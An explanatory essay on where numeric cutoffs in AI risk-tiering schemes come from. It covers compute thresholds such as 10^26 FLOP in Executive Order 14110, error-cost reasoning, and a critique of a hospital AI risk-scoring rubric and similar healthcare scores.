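# Where numeric cutoffs in AI risk tiering come from and how they are defended

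## What a numeric cutoff does in a risk-tiering scheme

Governments, hospitals and AI companies often sort AI systems, or the developers behind them, into risk tiers. Everything in a tier carries the same obligations. A developer in a low tier may only have to follow ordinary law, while one in a high tier may also have to notify a regulator, run safety tests or hold back a release. Many of these schemes assign the tier by comparing a measured quantity with a fixed value, called the cutoff. A system that passes the cutoff moves into the stricter tier.

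Every scheme of this kind has a quantity, a value to compare it with, and a set of duties that follow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested in 2024, defines a threshold similarly. The quantity is almost always a proxy, meaning something measurable that stands in for the risk. Regulators can't directly measure the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon, so they measure what they can and hope that it rises and falls with the risk.

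One of the three proxies that matter most here is a point total. A hospital considering an AI tool might fill in a rubric, a scoring sheet that turns answers about the tool into points. The tool might get some points if it influences treatment and more if no clinician checks its output. If the total is high enough, the tool gets a fuller review.

Another is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. The EU AI Act sets a cutoff at 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), and a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set one at 10^26. Ten thousand A100s at their rated speed would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25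 and about a year to reach 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, a rate at which it would take some 20 months to cover the tenfold gap between the two cutoffs.

The last is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing models. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) gives the example of a rule that would require developers of AI agents to add cybersecurity protections if their agents score highly on CyBench, a benchmark of hacking tasks.

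These proxies differ in how directly they indicate harm and how early a developer can measure them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats compute as a cruder proxy for risk than capabilities, because compute tracks risk only through the capabilities it tracks. But a developer can estimate compute before training begins, while benchmark scores require a model to test. Bommasani and Singer's group explain that this timing matters because a developer can hardly follow special rules about training data if it learns only after release that the rules applied.

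A compute cutoff also assumes that someone can reliably measure or report the compute, that the cutoff separates riskier systems from safer ones, and that it will keep doing so as the field advances. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists these assumptions, finds all of them problematic, and notes that regulators still rely on developers' self-reported figures.

### Why draw a line at all

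Because risk varies continuously, even a cutoff based on a perfect proxy would separate models with nearly the same risk. For example, a cutoff at 10^25 FLOP puts models trained with 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP in different tiers, although they are equally dangerous as far as anyone can tell.

The standard reply is that the law uses numeric cutoffs in many areas. Bommasani and colleagues concede that thresholds are imperfect for this reason, but point to existing examples. US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain federal recordkeeping duties. The Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely once they have $250 billion in assets, though nobody supposes that a bank suddenly becomes dangerous at that size. EU regulators give online platforms closer attention at 45 million monthly users, and children's products in the US may contain up to 100 parts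 per million of lead.

Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI compare cutoffs to speed limits in the scoping section of *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a draft of the California report. They write that there is "something inherently arbitrary" about a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66, but governments set speed limits anyway. Speed limits are predictable, because drivers know them in advance, and easy to enforce, because a police officer needs only a speed reading and doesn't have to assess how risky a particular driver is. A compute cutoff has similar advantages. Developers budget their compute beforehand, and most will be far enough from the cutoff to know which side they are on. Judging each system individually would track risk more closely, but it requires someone with the expertise to do it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell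 (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that cutoffs on compute or cost may be the only workable proxy until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI risks well.

This is a good defence of having a line but a weaker defence of any particular line, because the speed-limit comparison supports an arbitrary choice only between close values, such as 65 and 66 miles per hour. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give numbers. The training compute above which they would ban a training run ranges from 10^24 FLOP in one proposal to 10^27 in two others. Some spread is to be expected because the proposals differ in design, but choosing between cutoffs that differ by a factor of a thousand needs a reason beyond convention.

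### Two kinds of error

Reasons for or against a cutoff can come from the mistakes it produces. It can place a harmless system in a strict tier (false inclusion) or leave a dangerous one in a lenient tier (false exclusion). The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes both mistakes for compute cutoffs, which may miss small models with harmful capabilities and may overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only benign ones.

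Moving the cutoff can reduce either the number of dangerous models missed or the number of harmless ones burdened, but reducing both requires a better proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler weighed the options in 2024, when they placed the most advanced models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A cutoff above that range would focus attention on the next generation, whose abilities were hardest to predict, but might miss dangerous models that already existed. A cutoff below it would provide what they call a "margin of safety", but would burden more developers whose models later turned out to be harmless.

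### Deriving a cutoff from the costs of error

If both errors cause harm, decision theory gives a rule for setting the cutoff, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for computer classifiers.

Let A be the cost of over-regulating a harmless system and B the cost of missing a dangerous one, and let p be the probability that a given system is dangerous. Putting the system in the strict tier is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of doing so is (1 − p) × A. Leaving it in the lenient tier is a mistake only if it is dangerous, which gives p × B. The strict tier becomes the cheaper choice once p × B exceeds (1 − p) × A, and rearranging that gives the rule:

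strict tier if p > A / (A + B)

Suppose that missing a dangerous system is 19 times as bad as over-regulating a harmless one. Then strict treatment is better when the probability that a system is dangerous is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Among 100 systems at exactly 5%, about five are dangerous and 95 are harmless. If over-regulating one harmless system counts as one unit of harm, treating all 100 strictly does 95 units of harm, and treating them all leniently does 5 × 19, which is also 95. At 6%, strict treatment does less harm (94 units against 114), and at 4%, lenient treatment does less (76 against 96).

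*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer with introducing this way of reasoning about treatment to medicine. The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a cutoff how someone weighs the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) points out that a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not at any lower risk, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. He need not have thought about the ratio. Similarly, a regulator who picks a cutoff has taken a position on how bad the two errors are relative to each other, even if the regulator has never stated it.

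*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same logic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, release makes sense only if the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 in 100 or lower. A regulator who starts from even odds would need clean results on at least 915 tests if the harm occurs at a rate of one in 100, and on at least 92,097 if the rate is one in 10,000. According to the paper, the smaller number is comfortably within reach of existing practice, but the larger one is not. A ratio of harms can therefore set a quite exact standard of evidence that nobody may be able to meet.

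### What the rule needs

The formula gives a probability, but a tiering scheme needs a cutoff in points, FLOP or correct answers. Converting one to the other requires a curve that relates the proxy to the chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in a hundred is dangerous at 10^24 FLOP, one in twenty at 10^25 and one in five at 10^26. If B is 19 times A, the formula gives a probability of one in twenty, so the cutoff belongs at 10^25 FLOP. If the chance of danger instead reached one in twenty only at 10^26 FLOP, the same values of A and B would put the cutoff ten times higher.

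In medicine, researchers can estimate that curve. Vickers and colleagues could fit a statistical model to biopsy results from 740 men, 192 of whom had cancer. There is no comparable data for catastrophic harm from AI. Koessler and colleagues note that past incidents provide little data, which leaves modelling and expert judgment. They describe deriving a cutoff by deciding how much risk is acceptable, mapping the paths by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finding the level of ability at which the estimated risk becomes too high. For now, though, they would use the result to inform a cutoff but not to determine it, because the estimates are so unreliable.

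A and B are also hard to set, for a different reason. A depends on what the strict tier demands. Casper and colleagues defend compute cutoffs most firmly for duties such as registering a model with the government, where catching a harmless system does very little damage. They want careful cost-benefit analysis for limits on how developers may release a model. The formula supports this distinction: if lighter duties cut A to a tenth in the worked example and B stays the same, the line drops from 5% to about 0.5%. Setting B requires someone to decide how much a human life is worth, or how cautious to be about a disaster that has never happened, and more data would not remove the need for such value judgments. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), which examines the accuracy requirement in the EU AI Act, calls the choice of an acceptance threshold "techno-normative", meaning that it is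 both a technical decision and a value judgment.

The simple version of the rule also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, but the developer of a dangerous system has to pay for compliance too. If the duties cost A whether or not the system is dangerous, the line in the worked example barely moves, from 5% to 1/19, or about 5.3%. The assumption that the strict tier prevents all of the harm matters more. If the duties prevent only half of it, the line rises from 5% to about 9.5%. Weaker duties are worth imposing on fewer systems, so choosing a sensible cutoff requires knowing how well the duties above it work.

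### The reasons people give for their numbers

Full derivations are rare even in older industries. When Koessler and colleagues reviewed how safety regulators decide what level of risk is acceptable, they found few that had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. AI cutoffs are justified in several ways. One is to derive the cutoff from risk, but most of the others are based on something other than where the danger starts, such as how many developers a regulator can supervise.

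- Derivation from risk puts the cutoff at the point where estimated danger exceeds an acceptable level.
- Position relative to existing systems means setting the line above, at or below the most advanced models of the day.
- A regulator may look at the number of systems caught, and choose a value that yields a manageable caseload.
- Cost can serve as the reason when the aim is to spare small developers, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training cost of $100 million as its line.
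- Precedent means borrowing a number from another law or industry, which is how most of the regulators in Koessler and colleagues' review seem to have arrived at theirs.
- Expert consensus would lend a number some authority if it existed, but on compute thresholds Bommasani finds "a clear lack of consensus" in the scientific literature.

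## A 15-point risk score for hospital AI

A point total is the easiest of the three proxies to check by hand, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) contains a compact example. The Council is a coalition of US healthcare organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector, and its cybersecurity group has more than 480 members, including hospitals, insurers and device makers. The guide is voluntary and covers AI tools that hospitals get from outside vendors. An appendix provides a template for rating a tool's risk before the hospital signs a contract, starts a pilot or connects patient data.

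The Council first describes the template's four tiers in words. Low-tier tools, such as email autocomplete, wouldn't affect patient care or cause significant financial loss if they failed. Medium-tier tools support decisions, but people review every output. High-tier tools, such as triage systems and automated recommendations on drug doses, substantially influence important clinical or financial decisions. Critical-tier tools, such as AI-controlled ventilators and insulin pumps, act with little or no human review where a failure could cause death, serious harm or catastrophic losses.

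A committee can also reach a tier by adding up points. It gives the tool a score from 0 (none) to 3 (high) on each of five dimensions:

- harm to patients if the tool gives a wrong answer
- influence on clinical decisions
- autonomy, meaning how far the tool acts without human oversight
- sensitivity of the data and the risk of exposing it
- risk of bias against some groups of patients

The total runs from 0 to 15 and determines the tier. Each tier keeps the controls of the tiers below it and adds more.

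| Tier | Total | Controls added |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–4 | Written list of intended and prohibited uses; vendor's disclosure of AI components and third parties; security and privacy review; user training; plan for human oversight; plan for downtime |
| Medium | 5–8 | Validation plan; monitoring plan; contract terms on AI updates and incident notification |
| High | 9–12 | Formal evaluation results; bias assessment and fairness monitoring; tested fallback procedures; full vendor questionnaire |
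| Critical | 13–15 | Documented clinical safety case; confirmed regulatory pathway where one applies; monitoring with alerts and escalation plans; independent validation "considered" |

Hospitals would probably notice the step from 8 to 9 points most. The Council's vendor questionnaire has 69 questions, and testing a fallback procedure takes more staff time than writing a plan. The tier can also change who makes the decision. A companion document, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), recommends that hospitals with 200 to 500 beds have a subcommittee review AI proposals and pass High and Critical ones up to a parent committee or to executives. For smaller hospitals, it suggests that a single High or Critical system might justify setting up a formal AI committee.

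If the point total and the Council's written definitions give different tiers, the higher tier applies. This matters because the definitions cover money, but none of the five scored dimensions does. Software that detects fraud and denies claims automatically might score 3 for autonomy, 3 for data and 2 for bias. Its total of 8 would make it Medium, but the definitions list such software as High.

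A tool also goes in the Critical tier, whatever its total, if it meets any of three critical triggers: it takes clinical actions without human approval, it makes diagnosis or treatment decisions directly, or its failure could cause severe harm or death. All of these rules can only raise a tool's tier, and nothing in the template lets a low total lower it. The Council has in effect accepted more false inclusion to reduce false exclusion.

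### Where the band edges come from

The Council gives no reason for the band edges, either in the appendix or in its account of the classification step. It doesn't cite incident data, a trial on past purchases or a vote among experts to explain why High starts at 9. The most likely explanation is convenience. The four bands cover five, four, four and three of the 16 possible totals, so someone may have divided the range into roughly equal parts.

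The tiers cover roughly equal ranges of totals but very different numbers of score combinations. With four possible scores on each of five dimensions, there are 4^5, or 1,024, combinations. Only one totals 0 and only one totals 15, but 155 total 7 and another 155 total 8. Of all the combinations, 121 are Low, 546 are Medium, 336 are High and 21 are Critical. Real tools won't be spread evenly across the combinations, so these counts don't predict how many tools will land in each tier, but they show how much the tiers depend on the cutoffs. If High started at 8 instead of 9, 155 combinations (15%) would move from Medium to High.

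They also show how hard it is to reach Critical on points. Critical requires 13 of the 15 points, so a tool that scores 0 on any dimension can't reach it. A ventilator controller that holds no patient data could score at most 12, even if it could kill many patients.

### Scoring one tool

Suppose a hospital buys software that controls the oxygen supply to a ward's ventilators. The committee gives it 3 for patient safety, because a failure could kill several people, and 3 for autonomy, because it adjusts the supply without human approval. It gets 0 for influence on clinical decisions because clinicians never see its output, 0 for data because it reads only gauges and valves, and 0 for bias because it treats every patient on the ward alike. The total is 6, which makes the tool Medium.

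At that tier, the hospital would write validation and monitoring plans and negotiate contract terms about updates. It wouldn't have to test what happens to patients when the software stops working, because tested fallback procedures are required only at High and above. Under the critical triggers, however, the tool is Critical because a failure could cause death, so it needs a clinical safety case.

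Other software summarises patient records for doctors, who can check the summary against the record. A committee might give it 1 for patient safety, 2 for influence on decisions, 1 for autonomy, 3 for data and 2 for bias, for a total of 9, or High. On points alone, the summariser would get closer scrutiny than the oxygen controller.

The ranking comes out this way because adding scores lets a low score on one dimension offset a high score on another. The oxygen controller is dangerous because it can kill people and nobody checks what it does. Holding no personal data is good for privacy but doesn't make patients any safer. Expected harm is a product, which is why the cost-of-error rule in the previous section multiplied the probability of danger by the harm from missing it. Removing the person who would have caught an error makes every serious error more likely to reach a patient.

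Adding points can imitate multiplication only if every point stands for the same multiple, as on a logarithmic scale. If one point of severity meant ten times as much harm, and one point of autonomy meant ten times the chance that nobody catches a mistake, then two extra points would mean a hundred times the expected harm, wherever they came from. But the Council defines only the ends of its scale, as "none" and "high", and gives no reason to think that the step from 1 to 2 on data exposure matters as much as the step from 2 to 3 on patient safety. Equal weights are also a value judgment, because a committee using them can trade a point of bias for a point of harm to patients.

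### How much work the triggers do

If a score of 3 for patient safety always means that a failure could cause severe harm or death, then all 256 sheets with that score would set off a trigger and be rated Critical. On points alone, 106 of them would be Low or Medium. Another six sheets reach 13 points without a 3 for patient safety, which brings the number of Critical sheets to 262. Of those, 241 would be Critical only because of the trigger. The point total would then matter mainly for sorting less dangerous tools into Low, Medium and High.

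That makes the wording of the triggers more important than the band edges, and the wording is loose. A wrong drug dose can kill, and so can a triage system that sends a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue. Read literally, the trigger about severe harm or death would make both tools Critical, yet the Council's definitions give both as examples of High. A committee has to decide how likely a death must be before it counts as something that "could" happen, and the score doesn't help with that. (Two committees may well decide differently, as they may on any of the five scores.)

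None of the five dimensions measures how often the tool is wrong, and the triggers don't cover this either. An accurate tool and an inaccurate one with the same job would get the same score, unless the committee counted accuracy under another heading. This is partly because the hospital fills in the template before it evaluates vendors, and the validation plan comes later. The total reflects how bad a failure would be but gives little indication of how likely one is.

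### Older scores and what critics found

Engineers were rating dangers with small whole numbers long before hospitals bought AI. In failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military developed in the 1940s, a team lists the ways a system can fail. In the common modern form, the team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency and for how hard it is to detect. It multiplies the three ratings and works on the failures with the highest products first. The Council's dimensions for patient harm and autonomy roughly match severity and detection, but it leaves out frequency. Multiplying rough ratings can also give very different failures the same priority. A failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 2 for detection has a product of 40. So does a failure rated 2, 5 and 4, although the first may be fatal and the second only a nuisance.

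The risk matrix is a related method. It is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell has a rating, often coloured green, yellow or red. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes these grids as so common that people use them without question. It notes that supporters recommend them especially when there is little or no data, and hospital AI fits that description.

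The best-known criticism of risk matrices is a 2008 article by the risk analyst Tony Cox, "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than one in ten. A matrix can put very different risks in the same cell, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

The blog Eight to Late (2009) calls the possibility of such ranking errors "seriously counter-intuitive" and goes through Cox's proof. For example, a grid might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and split each at 0.5, making four cells. A hazard below 0.5 on both scales is Low, and a hazard above 0.5 on one is Medium. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is Low, with an expected harm of 0.14 (0.4 × 0.35). A hazard with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is Medium,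 but its expected harm is only 0.09.

Cox also found, as Eight to Late explains, that a matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood falls as severity rises. If the two always add up to 0.75, as they do for both of these hazards, then every Medium hazard, not just the one in this pair, has a lower expected harm than every Low one. Ranking them by coin toss would then be more accurate than using the matrix.

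Hospital AI may well have a similar pattern, because a committee that worries about a tool tends to keep a person in charge of it. The chief medical information officer of WakeMed, a North Carolina health system, reports in Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* that all of WakeMed's AI so far has had a human between the tool and the patient. If other hospitals do the same, autonomy scores will tend to fall as patient-harm scores rise. Totals will then bunch in the middle, where they separate tools least well.

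The usual reply to Cox is that matrices are useful in practice. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management for practitioners, lists Cox's objections and agrees that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings from a matrix. But Talbot finds matrices very effective for getting timely results in a facilitated workshop and for presenting data. A rubric can help a committee in the same way. If a nurse gives a tool 3 for patient safety and an IT manager gives it 1, they have to discuss why, and the sheet records what they settled on. A busy committee can also use the totals to help decide which cases to take up first.

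This seems right, but it justifies the discussion rather than the cutoff, since the discussion would be just as useful if High started at 8 or 10. A hospital that uses a cutoff of 9 to decide whether to test a fallback procedure needs a reason for choosing that number.

### How other designers chose their cut points

Several recent papers propose similar scores. Most explain why there should be tiers but don't explain the cut points.

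Kumar, Sporn and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Healthcare AI Governance*, propose a framework called CAOS (Comprehensive Algorithmic Oversight and Stewardship). An oversight committee rates an AI system from 0 to 1 on clinical impact (CI), data sensitivity (DS) and operational dependency (OD), which is how heavily the hospital relies on the system. The risk score R is the length of the line from zero to the point that the three ratings define:

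R = √(CI² + DS² + OD²)

Cuts at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 divide the scores into five tiers. This formula handles the oxygen controller better than a sum does, because one high rating is enough to put a system in the top tier. A clinical impact of 1 gives an R of at least 1, whatever the other ratings are.

As printed, the formula can give an R as high as √3, or about 1.73. Kumar and colleagues call it "normalized", which suggests a scale from 0 to 1, and cutoffs 0.2 apart would suit that scale. A system rated 0.5 on all three dimensions gets an R of about 0.87, which puts it in the critical tier with robotic surgical assistants. Dividing by √3 would lower its score to 0.5, two tiers down. If ratings were spread evenly over all possible combinations, the printed formula would put about 73% of systems in the critical tier and fewer than 1% in the lowest.

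Under CAOS, a hospital that followed the printed formula would have to explain the outputs of critical-tier systems through full causal models and retrain systems in the top two tiers for fairness every six months. Kumar and colleagues justify the tiers by proportionality and the duty to avoid harm, and they point to similar thinking at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These reasons support watching riskier systems more closely, but they would support a cutoff of 0.7 equally well. The paper's account of the score includes no trial of the tiers on actual systems.

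The Governance Tier Score in *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR* (Rahangdale, Schildkraut and Wadsworth, 2025) is closer to the Council's rubric and is for psychotherapy that combines AI with virtual or augmented reality. A clinic scores seven factors from 0 to 3 and adds the scores, for a maximum of 21. A total of 7 or less brings light, practitioner-level oversight, 8 to 13 brings review by an existing ethics or IT committee, and 14 or more requires a dedicated oversight board that meets every quarter. The paper doesn't explain the cuts at 8 and 14, although 7 and 14 are one third and two thirds of 21.

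This score improves on the Council's in one respect, because Rahangdale and colleagues describe what each point means. For scale of deployment, fewer than 25 active users a month scores 0, 25 to 99 scores 1, 100 to 499 scores 2, and 500 or more scores 3, so two people scoring the same clinic should agree on its scale. More oddly, the score counts gaps in staff skills and shortages of money and people alongside clinical risk, data sensitivity, scale, project phase and autonomy. A small practice that routinely treats high-risk patients (3 points for clinical risk and 3 for phase), collects behavioural data (2), has fewer than 25 users (0) and lets the AI only advise (0) would score 8 on those five factors. If it also has major skill gaps and too little money, it gets 6 more points and reaches 14, which calls for the full oversight board. The paper considers such a board realistic only for large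 research institutions and well-funded companies.

Counting these factors can put the heaviest duties on the clinics least able to carry them out, though there is a case for it, since badly trained staff do make a tool more dangerous. A clinic's tier also depends on its history, because a clinic with light oversight moves up a tier if any single factor rises by a point, even if the total stays below 8. Rahangdale and colleagues describe four other tools in their protocol as prototypes that still need validation, and they don't report any test of the Governance Tier Score either.

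### One score with a test behind it

*Generalisable Overview of Study Risk for Lead Investigators Needing Guidance (GOSLING)*, by Arora, Loveday and colleagues (2024), does include a comparison for its cut points. GOSLING rates proposed research projects that need patient data from a hospital, including projects that would use it to build AI. A project starts with 50 points, and each answer multiplies the score. Genomic data multiplies it by 1.25, data about children by 1.2 and a partnership with a tech start-up by 1.4, so a project with all three has 105 points before other answers are counted. Answers that indicate lower risk reduce the score, such as ethics approval, which multiplies it by 0.85, and involving patients in the design, which multiplies it by 0.8.

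Because the tool multiplies, its designers can make a single answer force a High rating without adding a separate rule. Sending data by standard email, for example, multiplies the score by 10. A project that does this would score about 155 points even with every compatible discount on the form, and High starts at 70.

The study group set the weights by consensus, with comments from nine members of the public. It then tried the tool on 15 real and invented proposals, adjusted the weights to separate risky proposals from safe ones, and met in February 2024 to agree on the bands. Scores up to 30 are Low, 31 to 69 are Medium and anything over 70 is High. Unlike the other scores, this one has a stated reason for its cutoffs, which is that they match how a group of people who know data governance would sort a set of examples.

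The agreement is still thin evidence for cutoffs of 30 and 70 in particular. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the people who judged the proposals could see the GOSLING scores. They also chose the bands to fit the same proposals they used to check the tool, so good agreement was close to guaranteed. The nine published examples are also consistent with a wide range of cutoffs. The highest Low score is 29.1 and the lowest Medium score is 43.0, while the highest Medium score is 66.4 and the lowest High score is 85.1. Cutoffs of 42 and 84 would have sorted all nine the same way as 30 and 70. A real project with a score of 75 would be High under the 30 and 70 cutoffs but Medium under 42 and 84, and the published examples give no basis for choosing between them.

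Arora and colleagues call for testing the tool on more projects and in ordinary use. They present it as a way to sort requests before committee review, not as a replacement for the committee. They publish every weight so that researchers can lower their own scores before applying, which should improve some projects but may tempt other applicants to understate their risks.

### Refusing to add

Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, reject total scores. Their scale, HAIRA (Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment), rates how well healthcare organisations govern their AI rather than rating individual tools. It has five levels and covers seven domains, from leadership to monitoring. An organisation's level is the highest one at which it meets the minimum standard in every domain. A hospital with a governance body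 and documented validation but no live monitoring stays at Level 2, even if it otherwise qualifies for Level 3.

Hussein and colleagues justify this by arguing that one missing control, such as monitoring, can undermine strengths everywhere else. This directly addresses the problem with the oxygen controller, where zeros on three dimensions hid two scores of 3. They derived the levels from a review of published governance frameworks, in which they saw distinct steps in resources and decision rights. They haven't shown that hospitals at higher levels have fewer accidents. They note that there is little evidence on whether any of these frameworks work, and they recommend randomised trials to find out.

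A weakest-link rule also has a drawback, which is that it puts many more tools in the top tier. If the highest score on any dimension of the Council's rubric set the tier, a single 3 would make a tool Critical. Of the 1,024 sheets, 781 would be Critical, compared with 21 under the Council's sum, and only one would be Low. Software that handled sensitive records but couldn't hurt anyone would need a clinical safety case. Choosing between adding the scores and taking the worst one is therefore also a choice between false exclusion and false inclusion, and the Council's sum with triggers is a compromise between the two.

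A score from preventive medicine combines them more tidily. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* rates the practical usefulness of a medical risk marker on seven domains, each worth 0 to 3 points. To reach the top tier, a marker needs at least 17 of the 21 points, including a 3 for its link to a treatment and at least a 2 for clinical usefulness. A marker with 1 or less for its link to treatment can't rise above the second-lowest tier, whatever its total. The paper also states that a one-point difference has no precise clinical meaning. The same caution would suit the Council's rubric, where one point separates a written plan from a tested fallback.

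Hospitals can check patient risk tiers against what happened next, but none of these papers could do that with their own tiers. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* used a statistical model to sort patients by their risk of returning within a month. The cuts were at the 50th, 80th and 95th percentiles of predicted risk in 2017, so they were based on the share of patients in each tier and not on any natural break in the risk. The study then checked the tiers against 21,081 discharges from 2018 and found readmission rates of 6.5%, 18.5%, 47.3% and 81.1%, from the lowest tier to the highest. Someone could use these rates to estimate the effect of moving a cut. Nobody has published a comparable table of harm by total score for hospital AI tools, so there is also no way to work backwards from the Council's cutoff of 9 to the trade-off it implies.

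### What health systems do

Public descriptions of health systems' AI reviews don't mention a total score. Parkview Health, in Indiana, sorts tools into high, medium and low risk, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Tools that influence diagnosis or treatment go through rigorous validation, while scheduling assistants get a lighter review. Because the tiers depend on what a tool is for, a reviewer can usually place a tool without scoring it. Valley Health System, in New Jersey, has vendors fill in a detailed questionnaire about matters such as bias and retraining. An internal task force then writes a risk assessment with recommendations, and clinicians decide for themselves which products to use.

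*S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2022) sets out the questions that a committee at UC Davis Health, in California, works through for a proposed model. The committee first asks whether the model has a clear purpose, measurable effects and the support of the people it will affect. If it does, the committee looks at safety, accuracy, fairness and evidence. For safety, it uses categories from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which combine how serious the patient's condition is with how strongly the software's output steers care. These categories form a risk matrix with words in place of numbers, so leaving out the points doesn't avoid all of Cox's objections.

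The UC Davis committee had evaluated 20 models since March 2021 and approved 14, some on condition that a pilot went well. It declined to go further with one model because the people involved didn't agree on it, and it withdrew another from use over questions about fairness. Under the Council's rubric, by contrast, bias can contribute at most 3 of 15 points and isn't a critical trigger.

Bryan Health, in Nebraska, summarizes an AI tool's risks in a profile instead of a total score. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes how a central workgroup decides whether a proposed tool needs a full review. Five specialist groups, covering clinical matters, IT and security, law and compliance, quality, and data analytics, each have their own 12-question assessment. The central group then combines the findings into a risk profile for the team that will install the tool.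 The profile can show a serious security problem next to a good clinical result, whereas a total would combine the two into one number.

Joyce and colleagues, who work at Duke University and its health system, recommend that hospitals review tools by the probability and likely severity of a safety event, but they don't propose a numeric score. Duke Health puts much of its effort into monitoring tools already in use. Staff who report a safety event can flag that AI was involved, and a clinical reviewer then records the event's severity and cause. Dashboards track events by severity, tool and location.

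A hospital would need records of this kind to find out whether tools with 9 points harm more patients than tools with 8. One hospital would struggle to do this alone, since the UC Davis committee saw only 20 models in its early years. Joyce and colleagues suggest shared registries of how AI tools perform, and point to one from the American College of Radiology that already collects results from some AI tools across many organisations. To test a cutoff, registries would also have to record each tool's score at the time of purchase.

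## The 10^26 line in US law

The best-known cutoff in US AI policy, 10^26 operations of training compute, has had legal force, unlike the hospital cutoffs, which bind only hospitals that choose to use them. This cutoff went from an example in the appendix of a policy paper to an executive order within four months, and into state law within about two years.

### A number offered as an example

An early mention of 10^26 is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), which proposed rules for the most capable general-purpose models. In its appendix, Anderljung and colleagues looked for a legal definition that a developer could apply before training starts. They knew of no rigorous way to predict whether a planned model would be dangerous, and they thought no broadly capable model so far was, so they listed options without recommending one. The simplest was to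 cover any general-purpose model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP.

Anderljung and colleagues also use 10^26 as the level below which developers might get a blanket exemption. They estimate in a footnote that a training run of that size would cost close to $100 million or more in compute alone, so the exemption would spare academics and small companies. Using the figure as a trigger requires some reason to think that models above it could be dangerous, while using it for an exemption requires good reason to think that models below it are not. The paper supports both uses by showing that capabilities tend to rise with compute, which is evidence for using compute as the measure but not for choosing 10^26 over, say, 3 × 10^25.

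They also foresaw the main problem with a fixed number. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so models under the line become more likely to be dangerous. They suggested a cutoff that falls by formula as new models do better on standard benchmarks, much as US law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation. Another option they gave was to cover only models expected to outperform the most capable model already shown to be safe. This line would move automatically, but a regulator would have to judge whether a new algorithm or a better dataset had made a smaller model more capable than the safe one.

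### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, describes the models of concern by what they can do, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control (Federal Register, 2023). It required the Commerce Department to turn this description into technical conditions and update them regularly. Until Commerce did so, the order's reporting duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the training data was "primarily biological sequence data".

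The 10^26 line was a stopgap. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and what their safety tests found. These duties did not stop a developer from training or releasing a model. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told Time magazine that it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported a failed test.

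The order gives no reason for the number. The closest thing to an official explanation is in that Time article, Henshall's *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023), which cites Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank. Scharre had attended a briefing where an administration official said the line would miss current models but probably catch the next generation. This account is second-hand, but the available figures are consistent with it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had used a fifth of the compute needed to reach the line. At the growth rate Henshall reports, a doubling every six months, developers would close a fivefold gap in about 14 months.

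The White House may have taken the number from Anderljung and colleagues, whose paper had come out three months earlier. The match alone is weak evidence of this, because anyone looking for a round power of ten just above GPT-4's training compute would have arrived at 10^26.

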